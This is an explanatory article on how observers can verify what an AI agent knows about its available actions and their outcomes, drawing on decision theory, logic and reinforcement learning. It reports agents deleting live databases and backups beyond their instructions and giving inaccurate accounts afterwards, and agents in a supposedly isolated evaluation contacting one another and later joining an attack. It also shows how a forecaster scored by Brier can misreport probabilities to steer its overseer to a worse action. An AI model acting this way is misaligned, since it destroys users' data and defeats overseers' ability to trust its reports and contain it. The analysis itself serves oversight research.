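# Verifying what an AI agent knows about its own action options and outcomes

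## What there is to know and who has to check it

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to pursue goals. Some agents write and run code, and others manage a company's servers. To do either well, an agent needs some expectation of what its actions will lead to. Verifying that expectation means finding out, from the outside, which actions the agent considers available, what it expects each to cause, and whether those expectations amount to knowledge. The subject draws on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), the statistics of forecasting, research on the inner workings of neural networks, and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge).

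Suppose an agent looks after a server that fails repeatedly, and its only goal is to clear each fault. At each failure it can restart the server, which clears the fault with probability 0.6, or restore an old backup, which clears it with probability 0.1. An agent that restarts every time will fix about sixty failures in a hundred, and one that restores every time will fix about ten. If the agent gets a single action per failure, no strategy can fix more than sixty in a hundred on average, so a failed restart is not evidence that the agent chose badly. The two probabilities are facts about the server, and examining the server can't show whether the agent has them in any form.

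### Agents, options and outcomes

*Exo* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves as they run, describes agents built on language models as working in a loop. Software around the model, called a harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the action the model outputs and observes what happens, then repeats. One of the paper's examples is a site reliability agent, which keeps online services running and might manage one software rollout or a whole month's availability.

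*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it found out that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A loop that produces good results may not fit, since many things produce good results without aiming at them. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe and would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

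They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares, some of them icy. The mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left 30 percent. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that starts going left when it learns of the change had been acting on an expectation. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. It passes only if its designers count as part of the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar distinction and uses the term "outcome model" for the agent's representation of how actions relate to results.

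Five more terms need fixing.

- A *policy* is the rule by which an agent maps what it has observed, and its goal, to an action. "Restart whenever the server is down" is a policy. (*Exo* uses the word more broadly, for all the programmable rules that govern how an agent uses its model, its state and its environment.)
- An *option* is an action that the agent can in fact perform in its present situation. If the agent's credentials for the backup store have expired, restoring is not an option, however often the agent proposes it.
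- An *outcome* is the state of the world that follows an action. Often the most anyone can have in advance is a probability distribution, such as 0.6 for "cleared" and 0.4 for "still faulty".
- An *observer* is the person, institution or program that checks what the agent knows.
- A *self-report* is an agent's statement about its own abilities, options, past actions or internal states.

An agent's expectations about outcomes, taken together, make up a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define one as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. For the server there are only two numbers to get right:

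P(cleared | faulty, restart) = 0.6
P(cleared | faulty, restore) = 0.1

An agent whose estimates are 0.55 and 0.15 has a world model of the server with an error of 0.05. Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that can attempt a repair or look for an engineer. The better choice depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. They measure the robot's success against the best that any policy could achieve, which is also the fair standard for an agent whose best option fails four times in ten.

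Words such as "expects" and "believes" can suggest that an agent has more of a mind than anyone has shown. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and make no claims about mind or consciousness. Similarly, in the server example, saying that the agent expects a restart to succeed with probability 0.6 means only that something in its workings represents that probability.

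### Three questions

There are three questions to ask about an agent: what it can do, what it expects from each action, and whether an observer can trust its answers about either. Two accidents with coding agents show that these questions are separate, though they are easy to confuse because a single sentence from an agent may bear on all three.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, according to its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up the answer or been unaware of the recovery options. These would be different failures, but the answer alone could not show him which had occurred. If the agent had no representation of the rollback, it did not know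 what was possible. If it had one that its answer did not reflect, its report did not match its representation. It might also have made up the answer without any belief about whether a rollback would work.

A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was able to delete a storage volume but wrong about what the deletion would affect. In April 2026 the agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to fix it. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, this deleted the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume. The hosting provider later recovered the more recent data, Information Age reported. According to its own later account, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of a system that developers use for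 testing.

That account is a self-report. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes it, including the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything. But according to the same article, the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", which is hard to reconcile with that statement. The agent also explained itself only after people at PocketOS had confronted it with the damage. A language model can write a plausible confession from a record of events, whether or not "guessing" describes what happened inside it beforehand.

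Trust in an answer also has two parts. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the agent believes most probable. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with an accuracy of 99 percent. When he follows the linesmen and they are wrong, his call is honest but untruthful. This happens much more often in the server example. An agent that knows the right odds and reports its best guess will say that a restart will clear the fault, and it will be wrong four times in ten. An observer who counts those wrong answers as lies is blaming the agent for the uncertainty of the restart. Honesty is harder to check directly, because the observer usually can't see what the agent believes.

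### Why anyone has to check

Supervision, delegation and responsibility all assume that the agent knew what its actions would do. A supervisor who approves a restart relies on a prediction of what will follow, and that prediction is often the agent's. Richens and colleagues note that an agent is hard to audit or correct when it knows its environment better than its supervisor does. Delegation relies even more on the agent's knowledge, since much of the reason for handing over a task is to avoid checking every step. At PocketOS, one call to the provider's interface erased the volume without any request for confirmation, so the last check before the deletion was the agent's guess about what the call would do.

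Philosophers have worked out in some detail what a person must be aware of to be responsible for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on his awareness of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. The last two correspond to an agent's expected outcomes and options. Some philosophers hold that a person can be to blame while believing that no alternative existed, and many deny that blame requires knowledge proper. In a case by the philosopher Rosen, a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with what he takes to be arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, but this time it happened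 to be real. Dorfman wasn't justified in believing the chemist, so he didn't know it was arsenic, but he seems as guilty as if he had known.

A lucky true belief may therefore be enough to blame an agent, but it is not enough to hand the agent a server, because the agent may be wrong the next time something fails.

### A working sense of "knows"

For the purposes of supervision, an agent knows what an action will do if its expectation is accurate, the expectation guides what it does, and the accuracy is not an accident. Philosophers require more than this for knowledge, and technical researchers are careful with the term. Friedl and colleagues use it in a common-sense way, and Richens and colleagues decline to make deeper claims about what an agent knows.

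When outcomes are uncertain, an agent's forecast is accurate if the probability it gives matches how often the action works. If restarts work 60% of the time, an agent that gives a restart a probability of 0.6 is accurate even when that restart fails. An agent that is certain a restore will work is inaccurate if restores work only one time in ten, even if this one succeeds. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent's probabilities are accurate. Checking them takes many outcomes and a way to score forecasts about actions the agent never took.

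The other two conditions exclude agents that would look fine on accuracy alone. One agent might give 0.6 and 0.1 whenever asked, then toss a coin to choose between restarting and restoring. Its figures are right but don't affect its choice. Another might take its 0.6 from the manual of a different machine that happens to fail in the same way. This agent restarts, as it should, and its figure is correct. But if restarts had cleared this server's faults only two times in ten, the agent would still have used 0.6.

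### Four sources of evidence

No observer can look inside an agent and find a table of its options and probabilities, so the evidence comes from four sources, each of which can miss something.

- What the agent says: an answer can leave out what the agent has learned or assert what it never had, and the wording need not show which.
- What the agent chooses: a restart shows only that the agent ranks restarting above restoring, which is as true of an agent with the figures 0.9 and 0.8 as of one with 0.6 and 0.1.
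- What its internal states show: a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations, can find information without revealing whether the agent makes any use of it.
- What happens in tests: a test records what followed the action that the agent took, under the tester's conditions, and misses both the action it passed over and the conditions that nobody tried.

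Richens and colleagues compare evidence from an agent's choices with evidence from inside its network. Choices are available even when a company keeps the network's learned parameters private, but they can understate what the agent knows, because an agent with a good world model and poor planning will choose as if it knew less. A probe of the network may detect knowledge that the choices don't reveal. However, the researchers who train the probe supply some of the answers, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two jointly.

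All four sources can also agree and still leave the matter open. Suppose the agent always answers 0.6 and restarts the server at every failure, a probe finds the figure 0.6 in its activations, and the logs show that restarts cleared sixty faults in a hundred. An observer would see all this whether the agent knew its server or followed a fixed rule, "always restart", and had separately memorised a number from a manual. The definition of agency in Kenton and colleagues suggests a test to distinguish the two. The tester alters the server so that a restart clears the fault only one time in twenty, leaves the agent enough failures to notice, and watches whether it starts restoring the backup instead. An agent following the fixed rule would go on restarting.

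## Which actions are open to the agent and whether it knows them

An agent that keeps restarting the altered server may be following a fixed rule. It may also never have learned that it could restore a backup, or it may wrongly believe that its credentials for the backup store have expired. All three could produce the same log, so to tell them apart an observer needs a list of the actions that were open to the agent and a list of those the agent believed were open.

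An agent's list of its available actions can omit something it could do. The Replit agent may have made this error when it told its user that a rollback would not work. Omissions are hard to spot because an agent doesn't attempt an action it hasn't thought of, so the action never appears in a log.

An agent can also include among its options an action it can't take, such as calling a tool that isn't installed. This error is easier to catch because the call usually fails and the failure leaves a record.

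The remaining, less obvious error is for an agent to list the right action under a description it can't act on. Someone who has forgotten the code to a door is physically able to press any four digits, including the right four. "Enter the right code" describes something they could do that would open the door, but they can't act on that description because they don't know which digits to press.

### Knowing that some action works and knowing which

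Suppose a server's fault comes from either a corrupted cache or a bad configuration file, and the agent cannot tell which. The agent has two repair scripts. Script A fixes only the cache, and script B fixes only the configuration file. Let *s* be one of the two situations the agent cannot rule out, *a* an action, and Works(a, s) the statement that *a* clears the fault in *s*. "The agent can fix the server" then has two possible meanings.

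Weak claim: ∀s ∃a Works(a, s). In every situation the agent cannot rule out, some action succeeds.

Strong claim: ∃a ∀s Works(a, s). Some one action succeeds in every situation the agent cannot rule out.

The claims differ only in the order of the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). In the weak claim, the action may vary with the situation. This claim is true here because script A works if the cache is at fault and script B works if the configuration file is. The strong claim is false because it requires the same action to work in both situations, and each script fails in one of them. An agent that must act before it finds out which situation it is in has to choose a single action in this way.

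The distinction entered AI through work on planning. Most of that work assumed an agent with complete knowledge of its situation, as Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observed. Without that assumption, an agent considering a plan has to ask whether it has the information to carry the plan out, as well as whether the physical prerequisites hold. Moore's logic defines knowledge by possible worlds. According to a course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003), which lists his axioms, an agent knows something if it is true in every world that is possible given what the agent knows. "Know" therefore has a "for every" inside it, and the two claims become:

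Weak claim: Know(∃a Works(a))

Strong claim: ∃a Know(Works(a))

The strong claim seems to come out true if "run the script that works" may replace *a*, since that succeeds in both situations. To prevent this, *a* has to range over actions in a form that the agent can execute. "Run the script that works" is not in that form, because a command line needs a file name.

The agent can often get from the weak claim to the strong one by checking first. If it can check whether the configuration file is valid, then the plan "check the file, run B if it is bad and A if it isn't" succeeds in both situations, and the strong claim is true of that plan. According to the entry *Moore* in an online survey of theories of agency, Moore's formalism allowed for agents that act to find out how to reach a goal. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* gives a more general account that also covers programs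 with loops and requires the agent to have enough information at every step to know what to do next. Later logics of strategic ability make the same distinction for whole strategies. An agent has knowledge *de dicto* when it knows that some winning strategy exists, and knowledge *de re* when it knows that a particular strategy will win.

How much it matters that an agent doesn't know *which* action works depends on how much harm a wrong attempt would do. If both scripts are harmless, the agent doesn't need to diagnose the fault first. It can run A, check whether the fault is gone, and run B if it isn't. But if script A erases the only good copy of the data whenever the configuration file is at fault, trying both is no longer safe, and the weak claim is of little use.

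Moore's logic has limits as a description of real agents. Singh, in work on the logic of know-how, points out that Moore studied the knowledge required to execute plans rather than know-how itself. Moore's logic also has an axiom that the actual world is always possible given what the agent knows, so everything an agent knows must be true. An agent that relies on a tool that doesn't exist has a false belief, and describing that belief requires a logic of belief without this axiom.

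An agent with the two scripts can honestly answer "yes" to "Can you fix the server?" without knowing which script will work, so an observer who records only that answer can't tell whether it knows. The observer can find out more by asking which script the agent would run and how likely that script is to work. If the agent has no reason to favour either fault, it should name one script and give it a probability of 0.5, while giving a probability of 1 to the claim that at least one of the two works.

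### Must an option be something the agent is sure it can do?

"Run the script that works" looks like a bad entry for anyone's list of options, but decision theorists have found it hard to agree on what makes an entry good. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value U of each possible outcome O weighted by its probability given the option A:

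EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The formula allows A to be any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, notes that one could calculate a very high expected utility for the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Since nobody can bring that about now, the theory needs a separate account of which propositions are options.

One obvious account, which Hedden traces to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, says that an agent's options are whatever it is actually able to do. Hedden gives the counterexample of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. On this account she ought to ford the creek, yet nobody would call her irrational for turning back. The formula leaves out the danger because P(O | A) is calculated on the assumption that A happens.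 Given that Jane fords the creek, the probability that she tries and fails is zero. Suppose that crossing is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and being swept away −100, and that she gives herself a 70 percent chance of crossing. Fording then scores 10, while *trying* to ford scores −23 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100).

Hedden also imagines a twin of Jane's who has the same beliefs and desires but cannot cross the creek. It would be strange if Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, since neither can tell which of the two she is. He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Defining options as whatever agents *believe* they can do would make some options impossible, and defining them as whatever agents *know* they can do could give Jane and her twin different options, because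 a false belief is not knowledge. Hedden therefore treats options as decisions. On one theory of deciding he considers, both women can decide to cross the creek as long as neither believes that she would fail.

An agent can believe that she is able to do something without being certain of it. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, describes an agent who can walk a tightrope across a canyon and believes she can, but isn't certain. Because she has both the ability and the belief, she may be open to blame for not crossing, although caution seems reasonable. Koon reports that Hedden later gave up the belief condition because he found no way around the objection that decision theory cannot accommodate uncertainty about one's own options.

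Some philosophers instead require the agent to be certain that it can do something before that counts as an option. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz imagines Bob, who correctly suspects that a button is a light switch. Bob can turn on the light by pressing it, but he has to consider what else the button might do, so "turn on the light by pressing the button" should not count as one of his options. Mullen (2018) argues in a doctoral thesis that options are typically decisions that the agent is certain it can make. Requiring certainty leaves the agent very few options, though, unless options are decisions or something equally modest. An agent that has restarted a server a thousand times still can't be certain that the next restart command will succeed, so restarting the server would not be an option for it.

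The philosopher John Pollock took a different approach in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), rejecting action omnipotence, the assumption that an agent can perform any action it chooses. Without this assumption, the agent has to account for the loss from trying and failing, as in Jane's −23. Doubt about an ability then lowers the value of an attempt but doesn't remove any options. However, an agent may be unable even to try. A program that the operating system has frozen cannot even send a request that is bound to fail. If an agent doubts its ability to make an attempt, the original problem applies to the attempt itself.

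Koon argues that an agent's options don't depend only on its mental state. In one case, a man can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel will redirect his brain if he is about to decide on the woodchipper. He doesn't want to die, so the angel never acts, but he still can't decide to jump, because of something outside his mind. Koon also argues that if agents in the same mental state always had the same options, nobody would have any. Any agent could have a mental twin who will die an instant from now, and that twin has no options because it has no time to make even a decision.

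The drastic argument will not persuade someone who thinks that the doomed twin has the ability to decide and only loses the chance to use it. Software provides more ordinary examples of such twins. An operator can run two copies of one model on identical input, one with valid credentials for the backup store and one whose credentials expired a minute ago. The copies are internally identical at that point, but only one can restore the backup.

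Koon's own proposal is that options are complete combinations of the smallest movements an agent can control. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent would be the commands it can send. Both copies can send the restore request, so the expired credentials change the outcome of sending it rather than the copies' options. Koon accepts that this makes the number of options enormous. The view also has the awkward result that the man escapes criticism for passing up investing, which looked best to him, if something he knew nothing about would have stopped him from investing anyway.

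To check whether an agent knows its options, we have to define them independently of its beliefs. If an action counted as an option only when the agent believed it was available, no agent could ever miss one, and there would be nothing to check. Hedden's concern still matters for judging the choice itself, because an agent that picks the best action from a mistaken list of options has chosen sensibly.

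### Actions the agent has never thought of

An agent can search for actions that are missing from its list. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out when searching is enough. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Ordinarily the agent knows all the actions and has to learn only what they do. In the paper, the agent starts with only some of the actions, plus a special one called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent didn't know about. In a chess game, exploring means thinking, and for an agent with a command line it could mean reading the manual.

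The key quantity is the discovery probability D(*j*, *t*), the chance that the *t*-th attempt reveals a new action when *j* actions are still hidden and every earlier attempt has failed. D rises with *t* when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each spot they eliminate leaves fewer places to try. D falls when a mathematician looks for a proof, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. D stays constant if the agent explores by testing random candidates.

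Suppose exactly one better action is hidden, and the agent knows that it exists and what it would earn, but not what it is. The chance of still not having found it after t attempts is the product of all the chances of failure, (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t)). How fast D falls makes a dramatic difference:

| Attempts | Chance of still missing it if D = 1/(t+1) | Chance of still missing it if D = 1/(t+1)² |
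|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

With D = 1/(t+1)², the chance of missing the action is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which approaches one half but never reaches it. An agent that explored forever would have a 50 percent chance of finding the action.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … determines whether any method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour when a better action may be hidden. Behaviour is near-optimal if, with high probability, it earns an average reward within a chosen margin of the best possible. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this. If the sum grows without limit, a method exists. When the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does for 1/(t+1), the learning time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the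 precision required. When it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, the learning time can be exponential, so in practice the agent may never finish learning. In such cases, they advise a robot's designers to have engineers supply the actions by hand.

The learning method, URMAX, treats anything unfamiliar as if it would earn the maximum reward, so the agent keeps trying it until it has enough data. In each state, the agent explores until its chances of discovering a new action, summed over all attempts, reach ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, δ = 0.05 and a constant 1 percent chance of discovery per attempt, that takes 439 attempts. If the agent doesn't know how many states and actions there are, URMAX starts with guesses, runs for a while, raises the guesses and restarts, indefinitely. An agent using it will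 eventually do nearly as well as possible without ever knowing that its list of actions is complete, so good performance is poor evidence that an agent knows all its options.

The model makes two demanding assumptions. The agent must suspect that it is missing some actions, since otherwise it has no reason to explore. It must also have probabilities of discovering them, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the agent's subjective estimates. An agent that overestimates its chance of discovery will stop searching too early and take its list of actions to be complete.

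Later work has relaxed the model's assumptions. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) deals with robots that have a vast number of possible actions, only a few of them useful. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes, 2019) adds an expert who can mention things the agent hadn't considered. In the paper's medical example, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a gene the agent didn't know about. Innes shows that, with this help, an agent that starts out unaware of factors critical to success can still converge to near-optimal behaviour. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) lets the agent discover new states but keeps the set of actions fixed, so it doesn't help with omitted actions.

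### Buttons that are not there

Language-model agents also act on things that don't exist, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on web pages, office software and programming tasks, and found steps where something in the situation tended to mislead the agents. For each step, they saved the instructions, the history so far and what the agent could currently see. They kept only steps where this material contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and used another model to write variations. Then they gave the saved steps to different models and asked for the next action. A judge model, o4-mini, counted an action as hallucinated if it rested on something the situation didn't support, such as a button that wasn't on the page.

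In one case, an agent had to message two people about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike Chen's conversation to Mark Johnson's and failed. The screen still showed Mike's conversation, but the agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mike the message meant for Mark.

| Model | Goal cannot be reached | Last action did not have its expected effect | Pop-up distractions | All settings |
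|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7% | 20.5% | 15.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2% | 26.9% | 2.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 56.4% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

The highest rates came when users asked for something impossible, such as filling in a field that didn't exist. All four models did much worse on these requests than with pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because developers train models for conversation, where a plausible guess is often welcome.

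These figures do not estimate how often agents err in ordinary use, because the researchers chose steps that were difficult. The judge is also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on about 76 percent of a sample of 160 cases. The test measures actions that conflict with the evidence in front of the agent. Although the judge also reads the agent's written reasoning, the test can't show whether the agent represented the missing button as present or clicked out of habit.

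The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of 2026. But agents still make mistakes about their surroundings. In April 2026, the PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed wrongly about the scope of a deletion.

### What the observer leaves off the list

The people who supervise agents can also be wrong about what the agents can do. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during an OpenAI security evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

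Calling agents isolated implies that they can't contact other agents. In this case they could, and the design of the evaluation hadn't accounted for it. An observer's false belief about an agent's options may go unnoticed until an agent uses the overlooked option, whereas an agent's false belief about a tool usually leads to a failed call.

This kind of mistake can also distort an assessment of what the agent knows. If one of the agents had correctly claimed that it could reach the others, an examiner working from the evaluation's design would have marked the claim as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing each situation so that the evidence is fixed. In a live system, an auditor who compares claimed abilities with tested ones can catch an overstated claim much more easily than an ability that neither the agent nor the auditor has mentioned.

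Observers are also at a disadvantage when searching for hidden actions. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular unforeseen action, independently of the others. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If 1,200 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 percent.

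## Scoring forecasts when only one action is taken

An observer who has a complete list of the agent's options can ask for a forecast about each of them. In the server example, an agent with an accurate world model gives a restart a probability of 0.6 and restoring the backup a probability of 0.1. If the agent restarts at every failure, the observer can check the 0.6 against the log after a few hundred failures. The observer can't check the 0.1, because the agent never restored the backup and no one can observe what would have happened if it had.

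An error in the forecast for the action not taken matters because the agent chose the restart by comparing the two forecasts. Suppose restoring the backup works 90% of the time, but the agent puts it at 10%. The agent will restart every time and clear 60 faults in 100 instead of 90, and its log will look the same as that of an agent whose 10% forecast was correct.

### Acting and being made to act

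The probability that a restart works can mean its success rate when the agent chooses it, or its success rate if the agent had to use it for every failure. Suppose that on a different server, 60 percent of faults are light and 40 percent are severe. A restart clears every light fault but no severe ones, while restoring the backup clears a quarter of the severe faults but no light ones. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart will restart for light faults and restore for severe ones, so in its log, restarts work 100 percent of the time and restores 25 percent. If it had to take the same action at every failure, restarts would work 60 percent of the time and restores 10 percent.

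In the notation of causal models, P(cleared | restart) = 1 but P(cleared | do(restart)) = 0.6. The *do* means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what the agent has noticed about the fault. The two probabilities differ because the severity of the fault influences both the choice of action and the outcome. They would agree if nothing influenced both, an assumption that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) make in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* when they treat a forecast for each action as a forecast of that action's effect.

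Restarts have never failed in the log, so a supervisor who confuses the two might order a restart every time, which would lower the share of faults cleared from 70 percent to 60. Anyone deciding whether to overrule an agent needs the *do* probabilities and should ask for them in those terms. On the original server the agent can't tell one fault from another, so 0.6 and 0.1 are the answers to both questions.

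### An agent that knows what it will do

An agent can also have trouble reasoning about the actions it doesn't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. But suppose the agent can reason about itself as it would about any other part of the world, and so can work out in advance which bill it will take.

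An agent that calculates with probabilities has to divide by zero to predict the outcome of an action it is certain it won't take. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) / P(A), which is 0/0 when P(A) = 0. For example, an agent that is certain it will restart the server has no defined value for P(cleared | restore), so it can report any number without breaking the rules of probability.

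The result is worse if the agent reasons by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. If the search ends without one, it takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Here is the argument that the program takes the five.

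1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.
2. The program then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can establish this by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself.
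5. The program therefore proves S and takes the five.

The program's belief that the ten is worthless is absurd, but nothing will ever correct it, because the program never takes the ten and more thinking only reproduces the proof. The mistaken agent that never restores the backup is in a similar position, though its belief came from an ordinary error.

Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in this simple case, because "take the ten, get 10" has a very short proof, but in a world that is harder to predict, the spurious proof may be shorter. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour removes the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent predicts that going right would lead to disaster, because its circuits would then be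 damaged.

A stronger fix is to make the agent act against its own predictions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a version for agents that reason by proof, which must be willing to act against any proof that they will take a given action. For agents that learn from experience, Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, where the agent takes every action with some small probability and can't foresee when. Such an agent sometimes takes the ten, or restores the backup, and learns what happens.

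Random exploration has an obvious drawback, which is that the agent sometimes deliberately takes the action it thinks is worse. A subtler problem is that an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a candidate applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the candidate's character. A single random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, so the candidate could conclude from exploring that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would reject a candidate with a settled disposition to steal.

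Demski and Garrabrant use the ten-dollar bill case to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent computes when it considers an action it won't take, not because they worry that real machines will get stuck in front of the bill. An observer who asks an agent to forecast the outcome of such an action may therefore get a baseless answer, even when the agent isn't hiding anything.

### Paying for an honest number

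Now suppose the agent does have an expectation about each action, and the observer wants it to report both. An agent trained or paid to maximise a score will report whatever scores best, so the truthful report should score best. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. It is *strictly* proper if every other report scores lower on average.

A simple example is a version of the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950:

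Score = 1 − (o − p)²

Here *p* is the reported probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that reports 0.6 for a restart earns 0.84 if the restart works and 0.64 if it fails. If *q* is the probability the agent really believes, it expects to earn

q(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6, and 0.67 if it reports 0.9. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability the agent gave to whatever happened, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this score is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train language models to predict text.

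These methods require the observer to learn the answer eventually, so questions whose answers the observer can never check need a different approach. They also require that the forecast not affect which answer the observer sees, and this fails as soon as anyone acts on the forecast.

The problem comes from the middle term of the formula, q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is and lowers even a perfect forecaster's score. Honest forecasts average 0.76 for a restart and 0.91 for a restore, which is easier to predict because it almost always fails.

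### How a good forecaster recommends the worse action

Suppose the observer asks the agent for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher one, and gives the agent a Brier score for that action's forecast, with higher scores being better. An honest agent reports 0.6 for the restart and 0.1 for the restore, so the observer restarts the server and the agent scores 0.76 on average. If the agent instead reports 0.05 for the restart and 0.1 for the restore, the observer restores the backup. The agent's average score rises to 0.91, but the observer clears only 10 faults in a hundred instead of 60.

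The observer's records will look excellent, because the agent said that restores would work one time in ten, and they do. Boeken and colleagues would call these forecasts *observationally correct*, meaning correct for every action the observer takes, but not *counterfactually correct*, meaning correct for the actions the observer doesn't take. They compare the agent to a traffic forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, so every driver takes Route B, which the forecaster predicts accurately, and no one learns whether the Route A forecast was right.

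The incentive is strongest for actions that are certain to fail. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score always prefers to recommend a bad action with a certain outcome over a good action with an uncertain one. Sending the restart command to an unplugged server would never clear the fault, so an agent that persuaded the observer to send it could forecast a 0% chance of success and earn a perfect score of 1.

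No payment formula can fully solve this. Researchers usually credit the result to Othman and Sandholm, who in 2010 analysed a decision maker who picks the action with the best forecast. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), they found that in this setting no scoring rule that treats the actions symmetrically can make the forecaster strictly prefer accuracy about the chosen action without also giving it a reason to lie about the others. Boeken and colleagues extend the result, showing that when the choice always follows the forecast, no payment can make an agent *strictly* prefer honesty about the untaken action.

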